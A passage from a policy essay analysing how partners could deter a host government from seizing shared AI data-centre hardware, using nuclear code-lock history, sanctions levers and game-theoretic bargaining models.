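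The inspectors also found that the American commander in Paris relied on ordinary commercial telephone lines to control warheads in Italy and elsewhere, according to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*. The commander might have had trouble even learning that an ally had taken a weapon.

President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until officials had a plan to install coded locks, known as permissive action links. Officials feared both "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it. He chose the widest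 option, at about $23 million, over fitting locks only to the allied weapons on the highest alert, at about $3 million. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed what a lock might achieve, in order of difficulty. It could stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent troops from firing without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would deter troops from unauthorised use, but warned that they could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when somebody bypassed the lock.

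In papers that OpEdNews reprinted from the National Security Archive, an American official named Pender wrote that a lock could not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon but "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure". This is deterrence by denial, and it works only if the ally expects the lock to hold for as long as the ally needs the weapon.

No ally is known to have seized an American nuclear weapon, even before the weapons had code locks. By seizing them, West Germany or Turkey would have gained a few bombs but risked losing American protection against the Soviet Union, which mattered far more to them. This is good evidence that the threat of losing cooperation can restrain a host without any lock, at least while the host depends on its partner for survival and has little to gain from a seizure.

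### Greece and Turkey in 1974

The Turkish invasion of Cyprus in July 1974 tested that restraint, because Greece and Turkey both had American nuclear weapons on their territory and came close to war. The United States reportedly took bombs off Greek and Turkish aircraft and moved warheads from the field into guarded storage. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some tactical weapons still had no coded lock, 12 years after Kennedy's order. Fitting locks to the rest took about two more years.

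The fighting on Cyprus lasted less than a month. A lock that could hold for six months would have made a stolen bomb useless in that war, even if Washington had made no threats. Without a lock, Washington would have had to rely on threatening to cut off aid, and a cutoff might have taken months to hurt. Both governments would probably have left the weapons alone anyway, since neither needed a nuclear bomb to fight over Cyprus. But without locks, Washington would also have had to trust every local commander.

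The United States did punish Turkey for the invasion, with an arms embargo that began in February 1975. Turkey responded that July by taking control of American bases and suspending most of their work, though it exempted NATO tasks at Incirlik air base. The embargo therefore provoked a partial seizure, but Turkey did not touch the nuclear weapons, whose seizure would have most alarmed its allies.

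### Incirlik in 2016

Independent experts believed that about 50 American nuclear bombs were at Incirlik, in southern Turkey, when part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on the night of 15 July 2016. American airmen guarded the bombs, which were in vaults beneath aircraft shelters. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled the plotters' fighters. The government then closed the airspace, cut off the base's outside electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander.

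Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, which would have been little use for taking over a government. If somebody had tried, the locks would probably have mattered more than any threat. The coup collapsed within a day, so a lock that held for a week would have been more than enough. The plotters already faced death or life in prison if they failed, so American retaliation would have added little to their risk. The United States also could not have been sure whom to threaten, because it was unclear during the coup who would be in charge of Turkey the next morning.

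Partners in a data centre could likewise trust the host's government and still lose the site for a few days to rebel officers. Locks and a quick shutdown work against such people, but sanctions do not, because the rebels would care nothing for the host's export earnings.

The bombs later became a problem for the United States. In October 2019, during a dispute over Turkey's invasion of northern Syria, a senior American official told The New York Times that the bombs were essentially President Erdoğan's hostages. Removing them would have signalled the end of the alliance, but leaving them there was risky. Locks don't prevent this kind of leverage, because it comes from the hardware's location.

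### What a lock adds to a threat

Locks have mostly caused delay, which gives others the time they need to retaliate. On the earlier figures for a ten-month embargo, a host that seizes hardware with a six-month lock just breaks even if the embargo is certain to follow. With a ten-month lock, it breaks even if the chance of an embargo is 60 per cent.

The partners also have to use the time the lock gives them. Russia and the United States used theirs to negotiate and to remove the weapons. A partner that treats the lock as a permanent solution may have no plan when the host breaks it.

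A government holding seized AI hardware would have more reason to break the locks than Ukraine did. A few dozen missiles would not have let Ukraine dominate Russia or the United States, each of which had thousands of warheads, so Ukraine's leaders could reasonably decide that the weapons weren't worth $3 billion. A host that expected a seized AI system to put it ahead of every rival would spend many times that, and it could use its other AI systems to try to break the locks.

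Ukraine's warheads also grew older and more dangerous while it hesitated, which gave it a reason to settle. Chips age too, but they don't carry the risk of a nuclear accident, and an AI system that the host has unlocked may help to improve itself. Finally, Russia could count the warheads as they came off the trains and know when it had them all, whereas partners who recover every chip from a host will not know whether it has kept a copy of the weights.

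## Who could punish the most powerful host?

Russia and the United States could press Ukraine to give up its warheads because both were much stronger. The host of shared AI hardware, by contrast, is likely to be the strongest member. In most proposals the host is the United States, so its partners would have to punish a country that supplies much of their technology and, in several cases, much of their defence.

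### Where the computing is

In 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing.

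*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China at 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together at 79,000. These counts cover less than a tenth of the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had delivered, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

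The American share has probably not fallen much since. Carnegie expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Some newer American projects are abroad. Anthropic has leased a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus in Queensland, which will open in stages from 2027, and OpenAI plans a 500-megawatt site in Argentina, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. American companies will still use the computing at such sites, even though it is outside the United States.

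### Threats against the United States

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill lists threats that other countries could make to get the United States to join an international project. He argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by joining and would still control most of what happened. That argument doesn't apply to a seizure, because the partners would be demanding the return of something the United States had just broken a treaty to get.

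The table gives a rough judgement of how each threat would work as a punishment.

| Threat | Cost to the partners | Time before it hurts | Likely unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop supplying and servicing chip-making machines | High, mostly for the Netherlands, Germany and Japan | Weeks or months for servicing, a year or more for new machines | Possible, since few governments have to agree |
| Stop supplying memory for AI chips | Very high for South Korea | Weeks or months | Depends almost entirely on South Korea |
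| Sell advanced equipment to China instead | High, because it strengthens a country many of them fear | Years | Poor |
| Ban citizens from working on American AI | Falls mainly on the citizens | Weeks or months | Poor |
| Close markets to American AI | High, because local firms lose the best systems | Months | Moderate at first |
| Cyberattack or air strike | Possibly catastrophic | Hours | Very poor |

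The best-known lever is lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, using mirrors from the German company Zeiss. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so disabling machines in Arizona would leave the United States with its main supply, and disabling those in Taiwan would deprive everyone of chips. ASML also makes part of its light source in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production in return.

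South Korea's leverage would probably work faster, and it is perhaps the strongest any partner has. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, and two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. If they stopped supplying it, deliveries of new AI chips would shrink as soon as stocks ran out. But South Korea is among the partners least likely to cut off supply, because American customers provide much of SK Hynix's revenue and about 28,500 American troops help to defend the country against North Korea.

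Suppose the partners kept every new chip from the United States, and the world's AI computing doubled in a year. On Carnegie's figures, the rest of the world would go from 25 to 75 in six months, matching the United States. But 15 of the original 25 are in China, and the partners would need data centres for the new chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Unless the partners had prepared buildings and power in advance, many of the chips would sit in warehouses.

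AI talent gives other countries less leverage over the host than it appears to. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But a researcher who has lived in California for ten years may ignore an order from The Hague, and Washington could offer citizenship to anyone who stayed. The leverage would also weaken if the seized system could do much of the research itself.

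### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025, China tested what a supplier can get from Washington by restricting exports. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets containing them. China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in many products, including car motors and missiles. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week.

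On 12 May the two countries agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States from 145 to 30 per cent and China from 125 to 10. When China was still slow to issue licences, the United States restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up the licences. That month it also let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said was part of the deal over magnets.

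China announced much wider controls in October, including on foreign products that contained small amounts of its rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended the blacklist rule that had affected Nexperia's owner. The United States also cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. China kept the April licensing system.

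A supplier can therefore extract concessions from the United States within weeks, including on AI chips. But magnets were not the only pressure, since the tariffs were also hurting American shops and manufacturers. The concessions mostly reversed Washington's recent measures, and none required it to give up anything like a decisive military asset.

China also had advantages that the partners lack. Its government could decide alone and tolerate the losses, and it did not rely on American troops. Eight democracies would have to agree, and their exporters would complain from the first day.

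Using this kind of leverage also weakens it, because the target can respond by developing its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Replacing ASML would be far harder than opening a magnet factory, but a partner that threatened to withhold lithography machines would give the United States a reason to start. The partners should probably save the threat for an outright seizure.

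### How allies have fared

America's allies have usually given way when Washington threatened them over market access, and in a recent tax dispute the threat worked without Washington having to carry it out. In May 2025 a draft American tax law included Section 899, which would have let the Treasury list countries whose taxes on technology companies it considered unfair. People and companies from those countries could then have faced tax rates up to 20 percentage points higher, according to The Star's *Tax bill contains 'sledgehammer' for Trump to retaliate against foreign digital taxes* (2025). Congress left the section out of the final law after the G7 countries reached a deal, as Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026) explains. In January 2026 nearly 150 countries agreed to exempt large American multinationals from a 15 per cent global minimum tax, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

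European governments held firmer over Greenland. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire the island from Denmark. The European Union discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and American share prices fell. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary-general. Nobody can say how much the European response contributed to his decision. A seizure of shared AI hardware would probably resemble the Greenland case more than a tax dispute, because the United States would be taking something that plainly belonged to others. This may make it easier for other governments to unite.

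MacAskill leaves out one possible sanction, selling American government debt. Japan alone holds more than $1 trillion of it, and selling quickly would raise American borrowing costs the same day. Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after investors sold government bonds, so he does respond to this kind of pressure. But Japan would lose heavily on the bonds it had not yet sold, the Federal Reserve could buy the ones it did sell, and Washington could freeze those held in New York.

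The partners may have more influence by withdrawing their cooperation. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, and that the West can keep its lead only by pooling its demand and production. If so, F, the cooperation the host forfeits, is large even for the United States. An American government worried about China would have good reason to avoid losing eight allies in a week, unless it thought the seized system would make them unnecessary.

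### A project without the United States

Countries can also gain bargaining power by building an alternative. Abecassis and colleagues, 29 researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", pool their chips, researchers and data to train frontier models together. Alone, each country must either depend on foreign AI, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, or use less AI and fall behind. A joint programme would also give them "valuable cards" in later negotiations.

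Their blueprint is about independence, but it also bears on deterrence. If the partners had frontier models of their own, the United States would gain less of a lead by seizing a shared site. The bridge powers' own project would also need a host, perhaps France or Canada, which the other members could punish much more easily than they could punish the United States.

Computing power is the main difficulty. The blueprint relies partly on five European "gigafactories", each due to have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip equalled an H100, the five would add 500,000 to the 79,000 in the G7 countries outside the United States. That is a little over half the American figure for October 2025, though newer chips would count for more. But according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, construction had not begun by June 2026, more than a year after the European Commission announced the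 programme. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster to cost about $20 billion in 2028, but argue that the bridge powers needn't match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money.

*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool enough computing to make their dependence reversible, without trying to produce everything themselves. A pool of that size may be enough to deter the host, since the partners mainly need to keep functioning while they punish it.

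MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would ban frontier training outside the project, so joining it would take away much of this alternative. He suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, which would strengthen their negotiating position. They could use this to ask for a reserve, such as a finished data centre with its own staff that runs ordinary services and may train frontier models only after a seizure.

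### A tax on data centres abroad

At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump proposed to keep more American hardware at home by taxing companies that build data centres in other countries. He said "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", but gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

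Stan (2026) noted in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that none of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. Ifeng reported the next day that there was no draft, and on 23 November Outlook India still called the tax a threat in *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026). No bill or regulation is publicly known.

The proposal departs from earlier American policy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to help spread American AI technology around the world, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025). That month CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that the country that leads in deploying computing worldwide gains leverage over the rules for using it. Trump now says that China would take the data centres and that the most advanced AI must stay in American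 hands, according to Rainey's *Trump Defends Data Centers* (2026). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for superintelligence. A president who believes that will value G, the gain from seizing, very highly.

If the tax worked, fewer American assets would be within reach of foreign governments. Trump's only example was a data centre in Finland, where Google had said in September that it would invest €13 billion across four sites. Outlook India suggested that the tax might also affect a $160 billion pipeline of projects in India. The tax would probably not apply to existing sites, but it might discourage companies from replacing the chips there, and the sites are useful as hostages only while their chips are worth having.

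Under MacAskill's division of ownership and hosting, the United States would lose slightly more hardware than it gained if everyone in a shared project seized what they hosted. If it owned the same share but hosted 90 per cent of the hardware, it would instead gain 43 per cent of the total and lose about 5 per cent.

Companies may also struggle to build enough at home. Many American communities have turned against data centres, and anger over them helped Democrats in the November midterm elections, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries for the returns on a new data centre, but fifth if projects there take a year longer, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Those countries would gain leverage if American projects stalled, and the tax would reduce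 it.

### Who decides to seize?

The calculations so far treat the host as a single decision-maker. In practice, a president, a party faction or a group of officers would order the seizure, and their gains and losses would differ from the country's.

Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli analysed this problem for wars in "Political Bias and War" (2007). They define a leader's bias as his share of the gains divided by his share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 wants what is best for the country. One with a higher bias may want a war that the country would be better off avoiding, and if the bias is large enough, no payment from the other side will prevent it.

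The same ratio matters for a seizure. In the running example, the hardware is worth 100 to the host and the expected loss is 110, so the country as a whole should not seize it. But suppose the president personally receives 20 per cent of the gain, through power and prestige, and bears 10 per cent of the loss. He gains 20 and loses 11, so he seizes it. His bias is 2, so the partners need an expected loss of more than 200 to deter him. Even certain punishment would raise the expected loss only to 140.

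Some leaders have the opposite bias, because they may lose office over a recession while the gains go to others. Nikolay Marinov (2005) found that economic sanctions raised a leader's risk of losing power by about 28 per cent, for example from 10 per cent a year to about 13 per cent. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) found that dictators who rule through personal patronage were vulnerable because sanctions cut the money they used to pay supporters, while one-party and military regimes could often raise other revenue or increase repression.

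An American president in a final term doesn't face another election, though his party does. A seizure could also make public anger less dangerous to a leader if the AI system could replace some of the soldiers and officials whose loyalty he needs. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is unlikely to turn authoritarian because few democratic leaders want that, so the median leader is very unlikely to. This is reassuring about decisions the coalition makes by vote, but the host's leader could carry out a seizure without the other leaders' agreement.

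### Penalties aimed at individuals

Partners could try to correct the leader's bias by punishing him personally, with frozen bank accounts, travel bans or prosecution. Such penalties have a modest record. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho, who led a large study of UN targeted sanctions published in 2016, judged that the sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes and limited what the target could do in a little over a quarter.

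Prosecution would be even harder to use against American leaders. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited a year later. A 2002 American law authorises the president to use force to free Americans held by the court.

Personal threats can also make a leader less willing to back down. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argued that leaders who expect prison, exile or death after even a small defeat have reason to keep fighting a war that is going badly, since a worse defeat would add little to their punishment. A president who would face trial after returning the data centre might likewise prefer to keep it. The partners should therefore promise to drop the personal penalties if he returns it quickly, even though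 this softens the original threat.

It may be more effective to threaten the people a leader needs to break the technical locks and run the site. The partners could announce in advance that any engineer who helps will lose the right to work, travel or hold a bank account in all eight countries, and that any engineer who refuses can move to one of them with a guaranteed salary. Paying 300 specialists $1 million a year for five years would cost $1.5 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. The host could stop engineers from leaving, or find others who don't want to travel, but replacing experienced people would lengthen the breakout time.

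The partners could make the same threat to companies. An American firm with billions invested in Finland or India has a strong reason to lobby against a seizure if it knows it would lose those sites by operating the seized hardware. Washington could still order the firm to cooperate, and the firm would then ask the partners for an exemption. They should refuse, because every company will ask for an order if acting under one earns an exemption.

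## Does deterrence hold when seizure promises a permanent advantage?

Most of the penalties discussed so far work only if the partners keep their power after a seizure. A threat to freeze an engineer's bank account, for example, works only while the partners' governments still control the banks. But a host might expect the seized hardware to give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

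Such a host could disregard almost any threat. It would have to endure an embargo or a missile attack only until its AI systems found a way to overcome it. If its partners locked it out of a data centre it owned on their territory, it could take the building back a year later. No foreign court could try its leaders. Harsher penalties would deter it little more, because it would expect to escape those too.

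In the running example, an embargo that the host thinks is 70 per cent likely deters it if it expects the embargo to last about nine months. If the hardware promised a permanent advantage worth 500 instead of 100, the host would have to expect an embargo of more than five years to be deterred, and it would presumably expect to win well before then.

### Bargains that the stronger side can break

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to superintelligence. In its example, a country has an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour, and both would do better to split the stakes roughly 80 to 20 than to fight.

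Fearon finds two good explanations. Governments may hide their strength or resolve and so misjudge each other. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain, which is the commitment problem. Inspectors in a shared data centre help with hidden information, but not with the commitment problem.

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting many future dealings often keeps people honest, but it doesn't help the gunslingers, because one who is killed can't punish the other later. Partners in shared AI hardware would face the same problem if the host could permanently disempower them by seizing it.

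The problem also arises when one country is about to become much stronger. It would like to avoid being attacked before then by promising not to exploit its new strength, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise. Fearon argues that its rival may attack first, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several such cases to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In his version of Fearon's model, patient governments fight if

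Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy 20 per cent, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If one side's chance of winning is about to jump from 50 to 90 per cent, fighting has to destroy at least 29 per cent of the stakes to keep the peace.

In a shared project, the partners would want to act before the shift, perhaps by shutting the site down before the AI became good enough to be worth seizing.

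Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the two sides avoid war if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, but may fight if one concession changes it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

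Delivering chips in small lots resembles making gradual concessions. The danger is that one lot could take the host across a threshold, for example by giving it enough computing power to train a system that can improve itself. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it is, so the partners can't be sure which delivery to withhold.

Fearon suggests that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. A host about to open a larger site could likewise help its partners open theirs first.

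### When the host chooses the last round

Cooperation that rests only on future deals unravels when everyone knows which deal is the last. If everyone knew that the system would give its owner a decisive lead in 2030, the host would plan to seize it then, so the partners would plan to shut it down in 2029. The host would then plan to seize it before the shutdown, and the same reasoning would repeat back to the start, when the partners would decide not to install any chips.

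In practice nobody knows which year of cooperation will be the last, and that helps hold the partnership together. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to the host, and the host sees a 5 per cent chance that any given year will be the last. It then expects about 20 years of cooperation, worth 200. If it raises its estimate to 25 per cent, it expects only four years, worth 40. A single impressive result in AI research could cause the value of the cooperation the host would forfeit to collapse in this way, even if the partners had changed nothing.

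### When does it pay to break an AI agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to limits on AI which either could secretly break. Once one side detects a breach, both abandon the limits and race. The model has three quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning that race without a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, so a U(W) of 2 means that a government values winning twice as highly.
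- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

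With a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1, the agreement is stable if the first side to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below that. If U(W) is 2, however, the limit falls to 56 per cent.

Much therefore depends on U(W), which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie reason that it would be between 2 and 10 if governments valued extra territory and resources in proportion to how much they gained, and near 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they had. They use 1.5 as a compromise. If U(W) were 10, the agreement would be stable only if the cheat had less than an 11 per cent chance of winning. Their figure for P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Aarne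 and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without coordination.

A more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable. If P(doom) is a third, the limit for a U(W) of 2 rises from 56 to 75 per cent. If P(doom) is high enough, nobody would break the agreement even if sure of coming first. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, but when it is 5, P(doom) has to exceed 80 per cent rather than 20.

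Aarne and Petrie admit that the model is crude. Governments would probably rather lose to other people than die in a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit in their main example would fall from 74 to about 68 per cent. A government with a large lead could also slow down and take more care, so a high P(doom) might not restrain it. Setting cooperation at 1 for both sides assumes a very equal agreement, but the side that is behind can offer the leader better terms. If these raised the value of cooperation to 1.2 for the leader, it would keep the agreement unless its chance of winning was above 89 per cent.

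The biggest difference between Aarne and Petrie's model and a seizure is that their model assumes covert cheating. The cheat's advantage is the head start it gains before anyone notices, so quick detection keeps its chance of winning, P(W|D), close to 50 per cent. In a seizure, partners would notice soldiers at the gate within minutes, but the host would already have their hardware. The host's chance of winning would depend on how much computing power the partners had left, and could be 90 per cent however quickly they noticed.

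Technical locks can add to the host's advantage. Aarne and Petrie point out that if everyone's chips are locked and one state finds a way round the locks, it races against rivals whose chips are still locked. The partners should therefore be able to unlock their own chips as soon as the host seizes the ones on its territory.

### Adding retaliation to the model

Aarne and Petrie leave retaliation out of the inequality. It takes one further step, which is not in their paper, to add it. Let r be the chance that the partners disable the hardware, or otherwise cancel the prize, before the host can benefit, and assume that this leaves the host with nothing. The host then holds back if

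(1 − r) × U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If U(W) is 5, P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.9, r has to exceed about 75 per cent. The table gives the smallest r that deters the host at other values, with P(doom) still at 0.1.

| Value of winning, U(W) | If the host would win 60 per cent of the time | If the host would win 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none needed | 18 per cent |
| 2 | 7 per cent | 38 per cent |
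| 5 | 63 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 | 81 per cent | 88 per cent |

Reducing the host's chance of winning helps deterrence a great deal when the prize is modest and much less when it is large. For a very large prize, deterrence depends almost entirely on the partners' ability to cancel it. Oscar Delaney's estimates implied a 42 per cent chance that China would launch effective attacks on an American project. If the partners' chance of cancelling the prize were that low and the host would otherwise win 90 per cent of the time, the threat would deter the host only if it valued winning at no more than about 2.1 times cooperation. A kill switch that the host thought 95 per cent certain to work in time would deter it even if it valued winning at 24 times cooperation.

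These figures are probably too favourable to the partners, because a host whose seizure fails will not be left with nothing. It will lose its partners and some chips but keep its territory, its army and most of its economy. If that is worth 0.6 to the host, r in the main example has to exceed 88 per cent rather than 75. The host may also become harder to stop as it gets closer to winning, so r could fall from one week to the next.

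### The "suicide region"

A risk of catastrophe makes Aarne and Petrie's agreement more stable. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe does not affect a race already under way.

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI. The system has a value V and works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

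- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the system is worth 100 to the first player and nothing to the second, and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A catastrophe would reduce each player's payoff by 500, and deploying the system reduces the first player's by 10. Going first then yields 80 − 100 − 10, a loss of 30, while going second yields a loss of 100. Each player therefore rushes to deploy the system, even though it expects the system to do it more harm than good.

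With these figures, going first is better than coming second whenever the system is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the system is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 1,000 widens the region, because it raises the upper threshold to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

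Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation restrains its rival too. It therefore loses nothing by waiting, whereas in the AI race it loses 100. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if it would gain more than 137.5. That threshold rises as nuclear war becomes more destructive, so a worse war deters more, but only because a country can avoid it by waiting.

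### What if the second player keeps something?

Tan assumes that S is close to zero, since the winner would dominate the loser in every field. Raising S moderately makes little difference. If the second player gets a quarter of the value, the threshold for going first rises from 12.5 to 25, still far below the level at which deployment is worthwhile. The gap between the two closes only when the second player gets about 48 per cent, and at exactly half neither player has any reason to hurry.

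The required share is so high because the player who goes first loses only 10 more than the one who comes second. A host that seized shared hardware would also lose its partners' cooperation and perhaps a deposit, losses the partners would not share. If those losses totaled 100 and were certain, the threshold for going first would rise to 137.5, even if the second player got nothing. A penalty on the host alone can therefore deter a seizure that the threat of a shared catastrophe cannot.

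Tan proposes that a developer post collateral in advance and forfeit it if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To make the developer take account of both players' losses, the collateral would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A developer might also regard a smaller forfeit as a reasonable price for total dominance. The original objection still applies, because a host that won could take its deposit back, and a host that lost control of its AI would face worse losses than the deposit.

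Tan's assumption that the race has already begun matters more for shared hardware. Each player assumes that somebody will deploy, so it compares going first with coming second. Partners who share one system can also choose not to deploy it yet, which involves no loss in the example. The host should then act alone only if the system is worth at least 137.5, and a worse catastrophe would make it more cautious. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice before a race starts and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

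An outside rival could put the host back in a race. If China were not a member and seemed close to deploying its own system, it might deploy even if the host did not seize the shared one. The host might also distrust its partners' competence. Tan calls the resulting incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium". If the host thought its own system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it would gain an extra 50 by going first, which in the example would be enough to make it deploy a system worth nothing.

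Inspections can calm such fears while everyone is still far from the goal. Tan warns that they may have the opposite effect near the end, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. The partners would need to have an offer ready for the country that is behind, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits, before inspectors report that its rival is nearly finished.

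### How much would one site add?

All this assumes that seizing the hardware leads to a decisive advantage. One large site holds only a small share of the world's AI computing, so a small country that seized it would still be far behind the United States and China.

The United States is a more plausible winner, but it already has most of that computing at home. A seized site would add only a few percentage points to its share, and American companies might reach a decisive lead without it. Seizure would matter more if the shared site held the best model, or if the members had agreed, as in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", not to train frontier models anywhere else. Such an agreement would therefore make this section's objection much stronger.

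### How quickly could a lead become power?

AI may speed up its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this has arguably begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. If anything like that happens, partners who plan the timing of their retaliation around past rates of progress will allow themselves too much time.

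But faster research does not by itself bring military dominance. Rendall and colleagues also note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A host that discovered how to find submarines would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

Nuclear forces now take years to build or change, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they report that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Slow production delays an attacker, but it also prevents the defender from quickly repairing a weakness that the attacker's AI has found. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to strike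 back, so that no single discovery defeats them all, though they admit that this might start an arms race.

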